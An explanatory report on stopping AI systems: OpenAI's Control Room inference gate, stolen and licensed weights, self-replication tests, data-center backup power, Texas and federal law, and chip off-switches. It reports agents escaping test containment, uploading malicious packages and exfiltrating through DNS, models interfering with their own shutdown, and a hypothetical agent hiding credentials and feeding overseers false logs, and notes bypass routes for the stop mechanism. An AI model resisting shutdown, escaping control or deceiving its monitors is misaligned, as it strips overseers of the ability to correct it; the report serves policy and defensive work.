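Some security specialists think the debate focuses on the wrong control. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argues that a large organization runs thousands of models, agents and outside services, so shutting them all down to stop one agent would do more damage than the agent. He thinks it matters more to be able to revoke one agent's credentials (the passwords and digital keys that let it into other systems) while everything else keeps running, and to keep an up-to-date map of which models and services each application depends on.

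The ThoughtSpot executive supports this with two incidents from 2026. In the first, some of Anthropic's models reached real computer systems during security tests because a configuration error had left a supposedly isolated environment connected to the internet. The models had been told that they were in a simulation. In the second, in May, RubyGems, a public code library, received more than 2,000 malicious packages, which researchers attributed to a swarm of OpenAI agents. He argues that no emergency shutdown power would have prevented either incident, but that tighter control over network connections and credentials would have helped.

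Other practitioners give similar advice in IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, a digital security company, recommends listing all agents and giving each workload its own identity, so that administrators can withdraw its access separately. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular would also route agents' requests through a gateway that monitors them for warning signs such as unusually large data transfers. These are sensible precautions, and the companies recommending them sell security products or services.

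Shutdown controls can include narrower measures, so the argument presents a false choice. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which works by blocking credentials. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. The company, which has a commercial interest in the product, says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. Lieu's bill also includes narrow measures, such as suspending one account or disabling one capability.

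Revoking credentials mainly helps the organization that issued them. Hugging Face could lock an intruding agent out of its own systems, but it had no authority over OpenAI's machines, where the agents were running. A victim in that position needs the operator to stop the agents, or someone who can make the operator do so. Containment is the better way to prevent an incident, and it probably deserves more of most companies' money. A shutdown capability is for when containment has failed, as it did in the tests that the ThoughtSpot executive describes.

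### Four questions of fact

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how far to trust a government with an emergency power. Others depend on what the technology and the people in charge of it can do:

1. Can a developer's own controls stop every copy of a model, including agents that work on other people's machines?
2. Does cutting the power stop a data center, given its backup supplies and the other sites that can take over its work?
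3. Can manufacturers build AI chips that stop unless somebody keeps giving them permission to run?
4. Will the people with the switch use it in time, and what does it cost if they are wrong?

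## Can a developer's own controls stop every copy of a model?

A developer can stop the copies of a model that run on its own machines, and OpenAI says it can now do so within 35 seconds for the models in its research. On November 9, 2026, the company announced Control Room, a central service that tracks research jobs and cuts off a model's output when somebody orders a stop. A developer may also be able to stop a licensed copy on a customer's machines if it planned for that in advance, but it cannot stop stolen copies or copies that the public has downloaded.

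### How Control Room stops a job

In August 2026, OpenAI still relied on its staff to halt a dangerous job (The Next Web, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggered an alert to the safety, security and research teams. The company expected them to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

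Control Room gives those people a single place to send the order, and lets monitoring software send it too. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects every research workload that uses inference. A workload is a job such as an evaluation, a large data-processing task or a reinforcement-learning experiment, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The job gets its output from an inference engine, which runs the model on the chips. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the sequence:

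1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's code asks Control Room for an identifier, the job ID. The request names an approved safety case, which is a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run.
2. Control Room records the job and returns the ID.
3. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends a request to an inference engine and attaches the ID.
4. Before answering, the engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission to run.
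5. If it does, the engine generates the output and sends it back.
6. When a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the ID as stopped. It then refuses permission at the next check, and the engine rejects the request.

Stopping the model works well against agents because an agent needs new model output for every action. The model generates a command, and a surrounding program runs it and sends back the result with a request for the next one. If an operator stops the model after the 80th command, the program can keep requesting an 81st but will receive nothing.

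The job's own code keeps running after the stop. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI kept the control out of that code because research jobs are decentralized and change too often to be a good place for critical protections. The inference layer has fewer and more uniform code paths. Putting the control there also makes it harder for the model to reach, since an agent is more likely to be able to tamper with the job it is part of than with the engine underneath. Palisade Research found in 2025 that several OpenAI models interfered with their own shutdown in controlled tests, according to Windows Central's *Elon Musk "concerned" by ChatGPT ignoring 7 shutdown commands in a row*.

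Cutting off a model's output doesn't undo what the model has already done. A program that an agent started before the stop can keep running afterward, and the malicious packages uploaded to RubyGems in May would have stayed there until someone removed them. Responders would still have to find and clean up whatever the agents left behind.

### Why a stop can take 35 seconds

According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*, OpenAI defines the 35 seconds as the maximum time between Control Room receiving a stop instruction and the moment when "further progress is no longer possible". The company attributes the delay to a cache, a temporary store of recent answers.

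OpenAI's research produces so many requests that checking each one with a central service would be slow. A cache can reuse a recent approval for many requests until the approval expires. If an operator stops a job just after the cache has stored an approval, the job can continue until that approval expires.

OpenAI says it is working to bring the delay down to zero. It could do this by having Control Room send a cancellation to every engine as soon as an operator stops a job. But an engine that failed to receive the cancellation would keep running, so the company would still need approvals that expire as a backup.

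ETV Bharat and The Indian Express describe a check before an engine begins a request. A model may spend several minutes on one difficult answer, so if the 35-second limit holds in every case, the engine must also be able to interrupt an answer it has already started.

A rough calculation shows how much a group of agents could do in that time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that about 1,200 agents were active in the July evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach. Suppose that 1,200 agents run under one job ID and that each generates 50 tokens, or word fragments, per second. In 35 seconds they would produce:

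1,200 × 50 × 35 = 2,100,000 tokens

That is roughly 1.6 million words. Each agent's share is 1,750 tokens. If a typical command took 100 tokens, each agent could issue 17 commands, and the whole group about 20,000. The real numbers would be lower, because agents also use tokens for reasoning and wait for commands to finish. Seventeen commands are enough to delete files or send a stolen password to another server, but probably not to plan and carry out a new attack.

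At the same speed, the agents could produce 108 million tokens in the 30 minutes that OpenAI's staff had to assess an alert under the August procedure. Control Room's 35 seconds start only when the order to stop arrives. In September, OpenAI took about two and a half hours after an alert to stop one training run. The calculation also assumes that all the agents run under a single job ID. If they were spread over many jobs, an operator would first have to work out which ones to stop.

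### A permission to run

An inference engine needs Control Room's permission to produce any output. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that engines deny requests whenever they cannot get authorization, whether because of a technical fault or deliberate interference. An attacker who disabled Control Room would therefore halt OpenAI's research models rather than free them. OpenAI's software applies the principle that Mark Nitzberg proposed for chips.

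Control Room stops jobs when the machinery breaks down, but otherwise keeps approving a job until somebody tells it to stop. A job therefore continues if the monitor misses the problem, a researcher hesitates, or the order never reaches the service. OpenAI could reduce this risk by making job IDs expire unless a person renewed them, although a forgotten renewal would then interrupt a harmless experiment.

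Failing closed also means that any long outage of Control Room stops the research that depends on it, so engineers would be under pressure to switch the check off until they had repaired the service. A company that did so would lose its protection while Control Room was down. At the time of the announcement, OpenAI had the fail-closed mode running for research on its frontier models and expected to extend it to other research within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

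The more serious weakness is that Control Room works only if the inference engine contains its check. An inference engine is ordinary software, and someone with access to the weights and spare chips could run the model on a different one that never contacts Control Room. CIOL reports that OpenAI continuously looks for such engines, using automated checks and AI agents. The danger is realistic, because the agents in the July breach got past their restrictions by exploiting weaknesses in shared research infrastructure. Control Room's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the weights and chips are secured.

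Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said in September 2025 that future AI infrastructure would need safety features in the hardware itself, including kill switches, according to TechRadar's *The models are really devious*.

### What Control Room leaves out

Control Room covers research jobs that request output from a model. These include reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, so a run would soon stall if the model couldn't produce them. Control Room would probably not stop pretraining, the earlier stage of training, because the model learns by predicting the next word in a fixed collection of text, which doesn't require an inference engine. OpenAI would have to end a pretraining run with its ordinary tools for managing clusters. A full shutdown under a law like SB 1047, which defined the term to include training, would require both Control Room and those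 tools.

The system also doesn't cover ChatGPT or the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models. Raj reports that, according to OpenAI, its public services run on more centralized infrastructure and already have ways to take a model down. This is plausible, because companies routinely replace models and withdraw faulty ones. But the 35-second limit applies to research jobs, so it doesn't show how quickly OpenAI could withdraw a public model.

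It is less clear what happens to the agents OpenAI's employees use in their daily work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 18, describes the safeguards for each stage of a model's life. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the company no longer connects its training environments for frontier models to the live internet. But employees can give a model access to more of the internet, the Slack messaging system, code repositories and internal infrastructure. At that stage OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment (its tendency to behave as intended), system-level protections and real-time monitoring. IT之家 describes Control Room as a control on research workloads. If it does not also cover employees' agents, the company's most carefully described switch cannot stop some of the agents with the widest access.

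All the performance figures come from OpenAI. CIOL notes that the company has published no independent measurements of Control Room's performance under different conditions and no outside security assessment showing that the check cannot be bypassed. OpenAI also has not said how often it has used the system to stop jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms.

An outside evaluator could order stops at random moments on a busy cluster and record when the last token appears. The evaluator could then disconnect Control Room to see whether the engines refuse every request, and try to run a model on an engine without the check. The first two tests could take an afternoon. The third would need a skilled team and much more time, and failing to find a way around the check wouldn't prove that none exists.

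OpenAI appears to be the only frontier developer that has described its stopping system in this much detail, which makes comparison difficult. The Indian Express mentions that Nvidia, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike have developed kill switches. Axios has described one sold by Salesforce's MuleSoft, but it helps customers control the agents in their own businesses, which is a different task from controlling a lab's unreleased models. Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, but that is little indication of how quickly it could stop a research job.

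### Copies that customers and partners run

Developers also let other companies run their models. A cloud company may host a model in its own data centers and sell access to it, or a bank may license a copy for its own servers to keep customers' data in-house. Whether the developer can stop these copies depends on what it arranged before handing them over.

The weakest arrangement is a contract that requires the customer to shut the model down on request. This may be enough with a large cloud company, which has engineers on duty and a business relationship to protect. It is slower with a customer whose staff have never practiced a shutdown, and useless if an attacker has taken over the customer's machines.

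A stronger arrangement is a license check. The software that runs the model contacts the developer's server at intervals and stops if it gets no approval, much as OpenAI's engines contact Control Room. But here the customer controls the computer, so an administrator who has the unencrypted weights can load them into other software that doesn't make the check.

A developer can keep some control over a copy on a customer's server by encrypting the weights and keeping the key. The server then has to request the key each time it starts the model. Refusing the key prevents a restart, but a copy already in memory keeps running until somebody stops it or the machine restarts. The server also has to prevent its administrator from reading the decrypted weights. Software alone cannot guarantee this, so the arrangement depends on security features in the chip.

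Some customers would reject any remote switch. A defense ministry that runs a model on an isolated network cannot let it contact a company's server every minute, and a hospital might not want its software to stop because of a fault at the developer. For them, failing closed would itself be a risk. A law that required a remote stop for every licensed copy would therefore make some private hosting impossible. If the law accepted a contractual promise instead, the developer would have to rely on the customer to stop the model.

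None of these arrangements is open to a developer that has published a model's weights.

### Stolen weights

Theft, like publication, puts a copy beyond the developer's control, so the developer has to stop the thief before the whole file has left. Larger files take longer to copy, which gives the developer more time. A trillion-weight model of two terabytes would take about 27 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second, and more than 18 days at 10 megabits per second. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic restricts the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold its weights, so that a large transfer is slow and easier to detect.

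Limits of this kind give the defenders time but don't help once the transfer is complete. The thief then needs chips to run the model. At two bytes per weight, a trillion-weight model needs more than 25 Nvidia H100s, with 80 gigabytes each, just to hold it in memory. Compressing the weights to half a byte each shrinks the model to 500 gigabytes, which fits on eight H100s, at some loss of quality. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip per hour, the thief could run it for $20 an hour.

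MIRI's proposed international agreement would let people keep up to 16 chips outside monitored facilities. Eight are enough to run a stolen model, so that limit would not prevent someone from running one.

### Whether a model could copy itself

A model that obtained its own weights and installed them on rented machines would escape its developer's controls, just as a copy stolen by a person would. Researchers call this self-replication, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models for many of the skills it requires.

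The institute's researchers Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2025) developed RepliBench, a set of 86 tests in 20 families. The tests cover four stages of self-replication: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, getting the weights out, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping it running there. Of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. With ten attempts at each task, it succeeded more than half the time in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine families on the hardest versions. The models could rent cloud servers and extract weights from simple security setups, but they had difficulty passing identity checks and setting up lasting copies. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

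In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the institute reported success rates on its self-replication tests of about 5 percent for 2023 models and about 60 percent for the best 2025 models. It added that an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

The caveat matters because the tests examine the stages separately and in simplified environments. A model that wanted to escape would have to complete all of them in a row. If it had a 60 percent chance at each of four stages, and the stages were independent, its chance of completing all four would be:

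0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13

The real figure could be higher, since a model might be able to retry after a failure. It could also be much lower, because security staff at a real laboratory may notice the first failure and end the attempt. The calculation mainly shows that a high score on the parts does not imply a high chance of success on the whole.

The institute's scores also predate the 2026 models that broke out of OpenAI's test environments, and newer models would very probably score higher. The 2026 incidents provide some evidence from outside a laboratory exercise, though they fall well short of self-replication. CIOL's summary of OpenAI's findings on the July breach doesn't mention any copying of weights. The model behind the agents was still running on OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI could have stopped all of them by cutting off the model's output there, wherever their commands were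 taking effect.

In the September incident, a research agent reached an outside chatbot through DNS queries, which computers normally use to look up the address of a website. Containment failed, but the channel was very narrow. A DNS query name can have only about 250 characters, so sending two terabytes that way would take around eight billion queries. An agent could use such a gap to ask for help or leak a password long before it could move a large model. Before resuming work on October 1, OpenAI decided to disconnect frontier training from the internet, which makes it harder to send small messages or move a model out.

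If a copy escaped, the first problem would be finding it. RAND's Michael Vermeer has considered what he calls "hunter/killer" AI agents, which would track down a rogue system and disrupt it. Hall describes this idea as far more speculative than unplugging a server. Vermeer believes local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far, in which the developers still had the model on machines they could identify. If an escaped copy were running on rented chips, the developer would need help from the company that owned them, and that company could cut the copy off only after learning which customer's server was running it.

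## Can cutting the power stop a data center?

If officials cut off grid power to the building where an escaped copy is running, the servers at most large data centers would keep running for many hours, because batteries take over at once and diesel generators follow. The switches that would stop the servers are inside the building, between the batteries and the servers, and belong to the operator.

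In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut an AI system's power fast enough. They think the courts are the realistic route if the companies involved won't act voluntarily, and they call the grid "at best a weak backstop".

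### The last step of a ladder

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to an out-of-control system in six escalating steps. Disconnection from the grid comes last because it is the least precise and costs the most.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | The developer, or the company deploying the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
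| 2. Voluntarily disconnect it from the network or revoke its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The system holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | The data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force others to cut its network links | Internet carriers, exchanges, the building's operator | One missed path is enough, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
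| 6. Disconnect the site from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

The sixth step matters only if the earlier ones have failed. They could fail because the developer refuses or is unable to act, because the AI system has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against the developer, or because people can't agree in time that control has been lost. A capable system could bring about all of these by deceiving or coercing the people in charge, which would make it, in weapon-safety terms, the common cause of the failures.

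The paper illustrates this with an invented case. A developer licenses its model to a mid-sized firm, which fine-tunes it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a colocation data center, where many companies rent space or machines. The license gives the developer no control over the finished agent, so the developer can't shut it down. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems, and creates so many credentials for itself that no complete list exists. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

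Colgan and colleagues chose a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware because officials facing a threat to civilization might disregard the law. They also excluded any agent that can establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order, since cutting the power probably wouldn't stop it. Even in this favorable case, they identify five ways an order could fail. These include difficulty finding the machines, legal and institutional uncertainty, and on-site backup power, which would keep the machines running even if everyone accepted the order as lawful.

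### One 100 MW site after the breaker opens

Power reaches a large data center through a high-voltage line and a substation. Before it gets to the servers, it usually passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which switches to stored energy when the grid supply falters. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid, describes three common designs in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

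In a centralized design, each UPS has a bank of batteries and supports 2 to 5 MW, while a decentralized design puts thousands of smaller units in the server racks, each supporting 3 to 4 kW. A rotary UPS stores energy in a spinning flywheel, which keeps a generator turning until a clutch connects a diesel engine.

Suppose a utility disconnects a site that draws 100 MW and has centralized batteries, with enough diesel generators for its whole load.

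- **At once.** The batteries pick up the load, and the servers keep computing. At 2 to 5 MW per unit, the site needs between 20 and 50 of them.
- **Within the first minute.** The control system starts the generators. The American standard for emergency generators, NFPA 110, includes a class that must deliver power within ten seconds, and a large diesel set can usually do so within a minute. Forty engines of 2.5 MW each would carry the site.
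- **From five to fifteen minutes.** Batteries of this kind typically run out somewhere in this period. If the generators had failed to start, the servers would now stop. Otherwise, the engines are already carrying the load and recharging the batteries.
- **After an hour.** The site has used 100,000 kilowatt-hours. At about 0.07 gallons of diesel per kilowatt-hour, the engines have burned 7,000 gallons.
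- **After twelve hours.** They have burned 84,000 gallons. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, sets twelve hours as its minimum for fuel stored on site, and many operators keep enough for a day or two. After that, the site needs roughly one tanker truck an hour.

Cutting the grid connection and having police turn back the fuel trucks would eventually stop the machines. But in the twelve hours before the fuel ran out, an agent with an open 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send out a two-terabyte model more than 25 times, so anyone using this approach would need to cut the network first.

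Some AI sites have less protection against power loss. Microsoft said in November 2025 that the grid supply at its Atlanta site was reliable enough to run its AI chips without on-site generators or UPS systems. Training can tolerate an outage because a run can resume from its last saved copy. Opening the utility's breaker at the Atlanta site would stop the chips almost immediately.

### When Virginia's data centers left the grid

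Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running without the grid. Well-documented cases have occurred in Northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centers.

On the evening of July 10, 2024, a protective device failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic equipment tried several times to restore the line, and each attempt caused another short circuit. There were six in 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second. About 1,500 MW of demand disappeared from the grid, and NERC determined that all of it came from data centers that had switched to backup power.

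Much of this response came from controls at many of the data centers that tolerate a brief voltage dip but switch the site to backup power if they detect several, typically three within a minute. About 1,260 MW left the grid when the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first. That load stayed off for hours because someone has to reconnect each site by hand after this kind of transfer. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, a NERC presentation on the incident, counts about 60 separate data center connections at 25 to 30 substations, each losing between 2 and 85 MW.

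A larger event followed on July 22, 2026. At 7:56 in the morning, a conductor pulled loose on another 230-kilovolt line, and about 3,800 MW of demand moved to backup power. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, calls it the largest transfer experienced by PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. A preliminary timeline in the presentation, from the local utility, Dominion Energy, shows a loss of 2,970 MW and another of 1,099 MW about a minute later, which together slightly exceed the overall figure. The customers returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

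Between these events, a transfer of about 1,500 MW occurred on February 17, 2025, according to PJM. Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* reports that NERC's chief engineer put it at 1,800 MW.

No utility was trying to stop a data center in any of these cases. NERC stresses that the customers' own controls, not utility equipment, disconnected the 1,500 MW in 2024. The events are still good evidence of how a data center would respond to a deliberate cut, since the batteries and generators do the same job whoever opens the connection. They are weaker evidence of how long a data center can run on backup power, because the longest transfer lasted hours. Neither NERC nor PJM reports how many servers stopped during the events.

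They also indicate the side effects of cutting off many data centers at once. When demand suddenly falls, power stations briefly produce more power than is being used, so the grid's frequency and voltage rise. In July 2026 the frequency reached 60.092 hertz, against a normal 60, and the high voltage from the first transfer caused more data centers to disconnect from the grid. PJM needed nine minutes to bring the imbalance back within its limit. A government that wanted to disconnect several gigawatts would be wise to warn the grid operator and do it in stages, even though that would give the AI system more time.

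Regulators see these transfers as a threat to the grid. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said that data centers are "disconnecting too early". Federal regulators ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards for data centers by December 31, 2026, and NERC expects rules in 2027 on riding through voltage dips. Those rules should keep data centers connected during minor faults, but they would leave the batteries and generators in place. A registration requirement in NERC's draft rules might help more in an AI emergency, because it would produce a list of people to call. It covers owners and operators of computing sites of at least 50 MW on high-voltage lines.

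### Sites with their own power plants

Diesel generators can run out of fuel after the utility cuts power to a data center. But a growing number of data centers have power plants that supply them every day, so opening the utility's breaker has even less effect on them.

RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* distinguishes equipment "behind the meter", on the customer's side of the grid connection, from "bridge power", which runs a site until full grid service arrives. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports that Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in on-site gas turbines. State policy also encourages on-site generation. According to Heatmap, Michigan, Oregon, Florida, Washington, Georgia, Illinois and Delaware were at some stage of enacting laws on data centers bringing their own generation, largely to protect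 other customers from the cost of new plants. RAND expects this shift to be limited because on-site plants need many of the same scarce components as the grid.

Unlike a diesel generator, a gas plant normally draws its fuel from a pipeline as it runs and stores little or none, so closing a valve would stop it within minutes. But officials would have to deal with a gas company as well as an electric utility, and any diesel generators on the site could still start.

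### Switches inside the building

A switch between the UPS and the servers avoids all these problems, because neither the batteries nor the generators can supply power past it. Many computer rooms already have one, installed for firefighters.

Article 645 of the National Electrical Code, a model code that most American states adopt in some form, covers computer rooms. It lets designers use less restrictive wiring methods if the room meets certain conditions, including a way to disconnect all the electronic equipment and the dedicated cooling. The controls must be within easy reach of authorized staff and emergency responders. They must also disconnect the batteries from the equipment they feed, because firefighters spraying water need the whole room to be without power. Pressing an emergency power-off button of this kind stops the computing in that room within seconds.

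But many large data centers have no such button. Article 645 is optional, and designers who follow the ordinary wiring rules don't have to install one. The article also exempts certain critical systems if the operator has an approved procedure for removing power, keeps qualified staff available at all times to advise firefighters, and installs fire detection and suppression. Operators tend to prefer these alternatives because someone who mistakes the button for a door release can shut down the whole room.

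Where shutdown buttons exist, each covers a single room. If the 100 MW site had twenty halls of 5 MW each, someone would have to press twenty buttons to stop it. Pressing a button sends a stop signal, and the control circuit is usually wired so that the servers keep running if the circuit itself loses power. Designers could wire it to cut power to the servers instead, but then a blown fuse in the control circuit would shut down the hall.

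The alternative is the operator's own shutdown procedure. Operators usually write these for maintenance, floods or cooling failures, and aim to protect the equipment and move customers' work to other sites. With a dangerous AI system, moving the work is exactly what an operator has to prevent. A suitable procedure might run as follows:

1. Disconnect the outside network links, so that the model can't send its weights or instructions elsewhere.
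2. Disable the scheduling software, which would otherwise restart the interrupted jobs on other machines.
3. Shut down the servers through the management network.
4. Open the breakers between the UPS and the racks.
5. Lock out the generators and the UPS, so that nothing restarts automatically.

The second and third steps depend on software that the system might have compromised, but the fourth doesn't if a technician opens the breakers by hand. In the Brown paper's example, the colocation operator could open just the breakers that feed the firm's machines and leave the building's other tenants running. The utility could not cut power to the firm alone, because its breaker serves the whole site.

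An order to the operator can therefore stop the machines much faster than an order to the utility, but it depends on the operator's cooperation. If the staff refuse or can't be reached, officials have to get into the building and find someone who knows which breakers to open.

### What Texas can disconnect

Texas already has a law on disconnecting data centers, known there as the "kill switch". Governor Greg Abbott signed the law, Senate Bill 6, in June 2025. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* reports that it allows the state's grid operator, ERCOT, to disconnect large users remotely when the grid is under extreme stress.

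The law grew out of electricity shortages. During Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, millions of households lost power while nearby industrial sites kept theirs. Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG told Utility Dive that the law could prevent a repeat. The law creates several powers over large electricity users.

Mandatory disconnection applies during firm load shed, when the grid operator orders blackouts because supply cannot meet demand. Utilities may then disconnect large customers, and the equipment for doing so must be in place before a new customer connects. Utility Dive says the requirement covers sites of 75 MW or more that connect from January 2026, while the law firm Butler Snow says it covers all noncritical customers served at transmission voltage and connected after December 31, 2025. On either reading, it does not cover data centers connected before 2026.

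A second power concerns backup generators. COMPASS (2025), a University of Texas policy summary, explains that large customers must disclose generators that can meet at least half of their site's demand but cannot export power to the grid. In an emergency, once ERCOT has used nearly every other resource, it can have the utility require these customers to act. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* lets the customer choose to "deploy the customer's on-site backup generating facilities or curtail load". A data center can therefore comply by starting its backup generators and continue computing.

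ERCOT must also create a paid service in which customers of at least 75 MW agree to cut their demand. Foley & Lardner's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads* notes that this service requires at least 24 hours' notice. That is too slow to stop an AI system that has just escaped. According to the law firm Pillsbury, regulators may require data centers built beside a power plant to reduce their consumption when the grid is under stress.

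Senate Bill 6 therefore can't stop computation at a data center that generates its own power. The law only requires the site to stop drawing from the grid, which serves the state's purpose whether or not the servers keep running. ERCOT can also order a cut only when the grid is short of power, so even a serious attack by a model, such as breaking into a hospital's computers, would not be grounds for one.

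Still, the law has some value as a precedent. Texas requires owners to install remote shutoff equipment before a site can connect to the grid. A legislature could also require remote shutoff on the breakers between the UPS and the servers as a condition of connection, and name loss of control as a trigger. Britain's proposed data-center clause would go part of the way by requiring operators to install what they need to obey a shutdown direction. Texas's approach would leave out existing sites unless lawmakers extended it to them.

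### Who could lawfully order a cut

Even a site without backup power would stay on if nobody had the authority to disconnect it. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a* (2026) summarizes the Brown paper's view that the problem is mainly legal. The people who wrote the rules for the American grid did not anticipate that officials might urgently need to disconnect an industrial customer because of what its computers were doing.

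**Federal emergency orders.** Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the secretary of energy require the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity in an emergency. The secretary can act quickly, and the government has been using the provision more boldly. *The President and the Power Grid*, an essay in the *Michigan Law Review*, discusses a May 2025 order that required a Michigan utility to halt the planned retirement of a coal plant. But the provision exists to keep electricity flowing. A secretary who used it to cut off one customer's power would be relying on a new interpretation, and the customer could argue that Congress had authorized the opposite.

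Under recent emergency orders, data centers would switch to their own power and keep working. On May 18, 2026, the secretary authorized PJM to direct backup generators at data centers to run as a last resort, before or during the level of emergency that can bring rolling blackouts, according to Gibson Dunn's *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power*. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that the department has usually used such orders to let power plants run as much as they can, free of the usual pollution limits.

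Utilities sell electricity to data centers at retail, and people in the field have for decades understood the Federal Power Act to leave retail sales to the states. The Energy Department recently argued that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission could set standard procedures for connecting large customers. Mark Christie, a former chairman of the commission, told Law360 that this would be "a great intrusion on state authority". Because federal power to set terms for connecting a data center is disputed, a federal order to disconnect one would almost certainly face a challenge.

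A state commission has a firmer claim to jurisdiction over the utility, but its rules on disconnection mostly deal with unpaid bills and unsafe equipment. Utilities can commonly disconnect a customer without notice if the wiring is dangerous, but the wiring at a site running a rogue agent may be safe. A utility that disconnected the site anyway would risk lawsuits from the operator and every other tenant in the building, so its lawyers would probably ask for a court order first.

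A judge can order the operator, who controls the relevant breakers, to shut off the power. Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if waiting would cause irreparable harm. But the government must first work out what law has been broken and by whom, and gather enough evidence to persuade the judge. In the paper's example, the firm's own logs show nothing wrong. Someone then has to deliver the order and make sure the staff obey it. Heatmap reports the paper's concern that the agent could copy itself elsewhere in the meantime.

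Ordering network companies to cut off a site's communications might contain an agent without shutting anything down. Colgan and colleagues think the available legal powers are ill-suited to this, untested, or both. A large data center may also have links to many carriers, and officials would have to reach all of them, because an agent could keep working through a single remaining connection.

These obstacles matter less if the operator is willing to help. A federal agency could phone a worried company and persuade it to open its own breakers in minutes, without going to court. The law's slowness becomes decisive when the company disputes the danger, fears lawsuits from its customers, or is relying on false readings from its own monitoring. A statute could help by naming an official who can order the operator to act and by shielding it from liability if it complies.

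Colgan and colleagues argue that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. This is largely true of the AI Kill Switch Act, which leaves companies to carry out an order and gives officials no direct access to the servers, as Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out. The Act would also do little in the paper's example of a mid-sized firm, because the firm would probably earn too little for the bill to cover it and the developer has no control over the firm's copy of the model.

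### Why one model can have thousands of addresses

The discussion so far assumes one known building. This is reasonable for training, since few sites in the world have enough chips and electricity to train a frontier model. But inference needs far less hardware. Colgan and colleagues stress that the sites that could run a dangerous system are therefore smaller, harder to detect and much more numerous than the sites that could have trained it.

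The eight-chip server that could hold a compressed trillion-weight model draws at most about 10 kilowatts, roughly what a fast home charger for an electric car uses. Leaving cooling aside, the electricity for one 100 MW site could run about 10,000 such servers, each with its own copy of the model. They could all be in one building or spread across thousands, with a few rented machines in each. Even the smallest data center connection in Bauer's presentation, at 2 MW, could supply around 200 servers.

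Rules written for large power users would not cover sites like these. NERC's proposed registration begins at 50 MW, about 5,000 times what one server needs, and Texas's paid curtailment service begins at 75 MW. An office building that added such a server would hardly stand out on its utility's meters. Electricity records could help inspectors find an undeclared training site, but would be little help in finding a single running copy of a model.

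Using software, a developer can stop the model copies it serves far more easily than a utility could by cutting the power. If a copy has escaped to rented machines, the machines' owner might identify the right server from billing records or network traffic, but could then switch it off without the utility's help.

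## Can AI chips be built to stop without permission?

A chip that stopped when its permission expired would halt a hidden copy of a model without anyone finding the server. Engineers already know how to build most of the parts. But in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviews 20 hardware controls and rates off-switches inside chips as "requires R&D", a category for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

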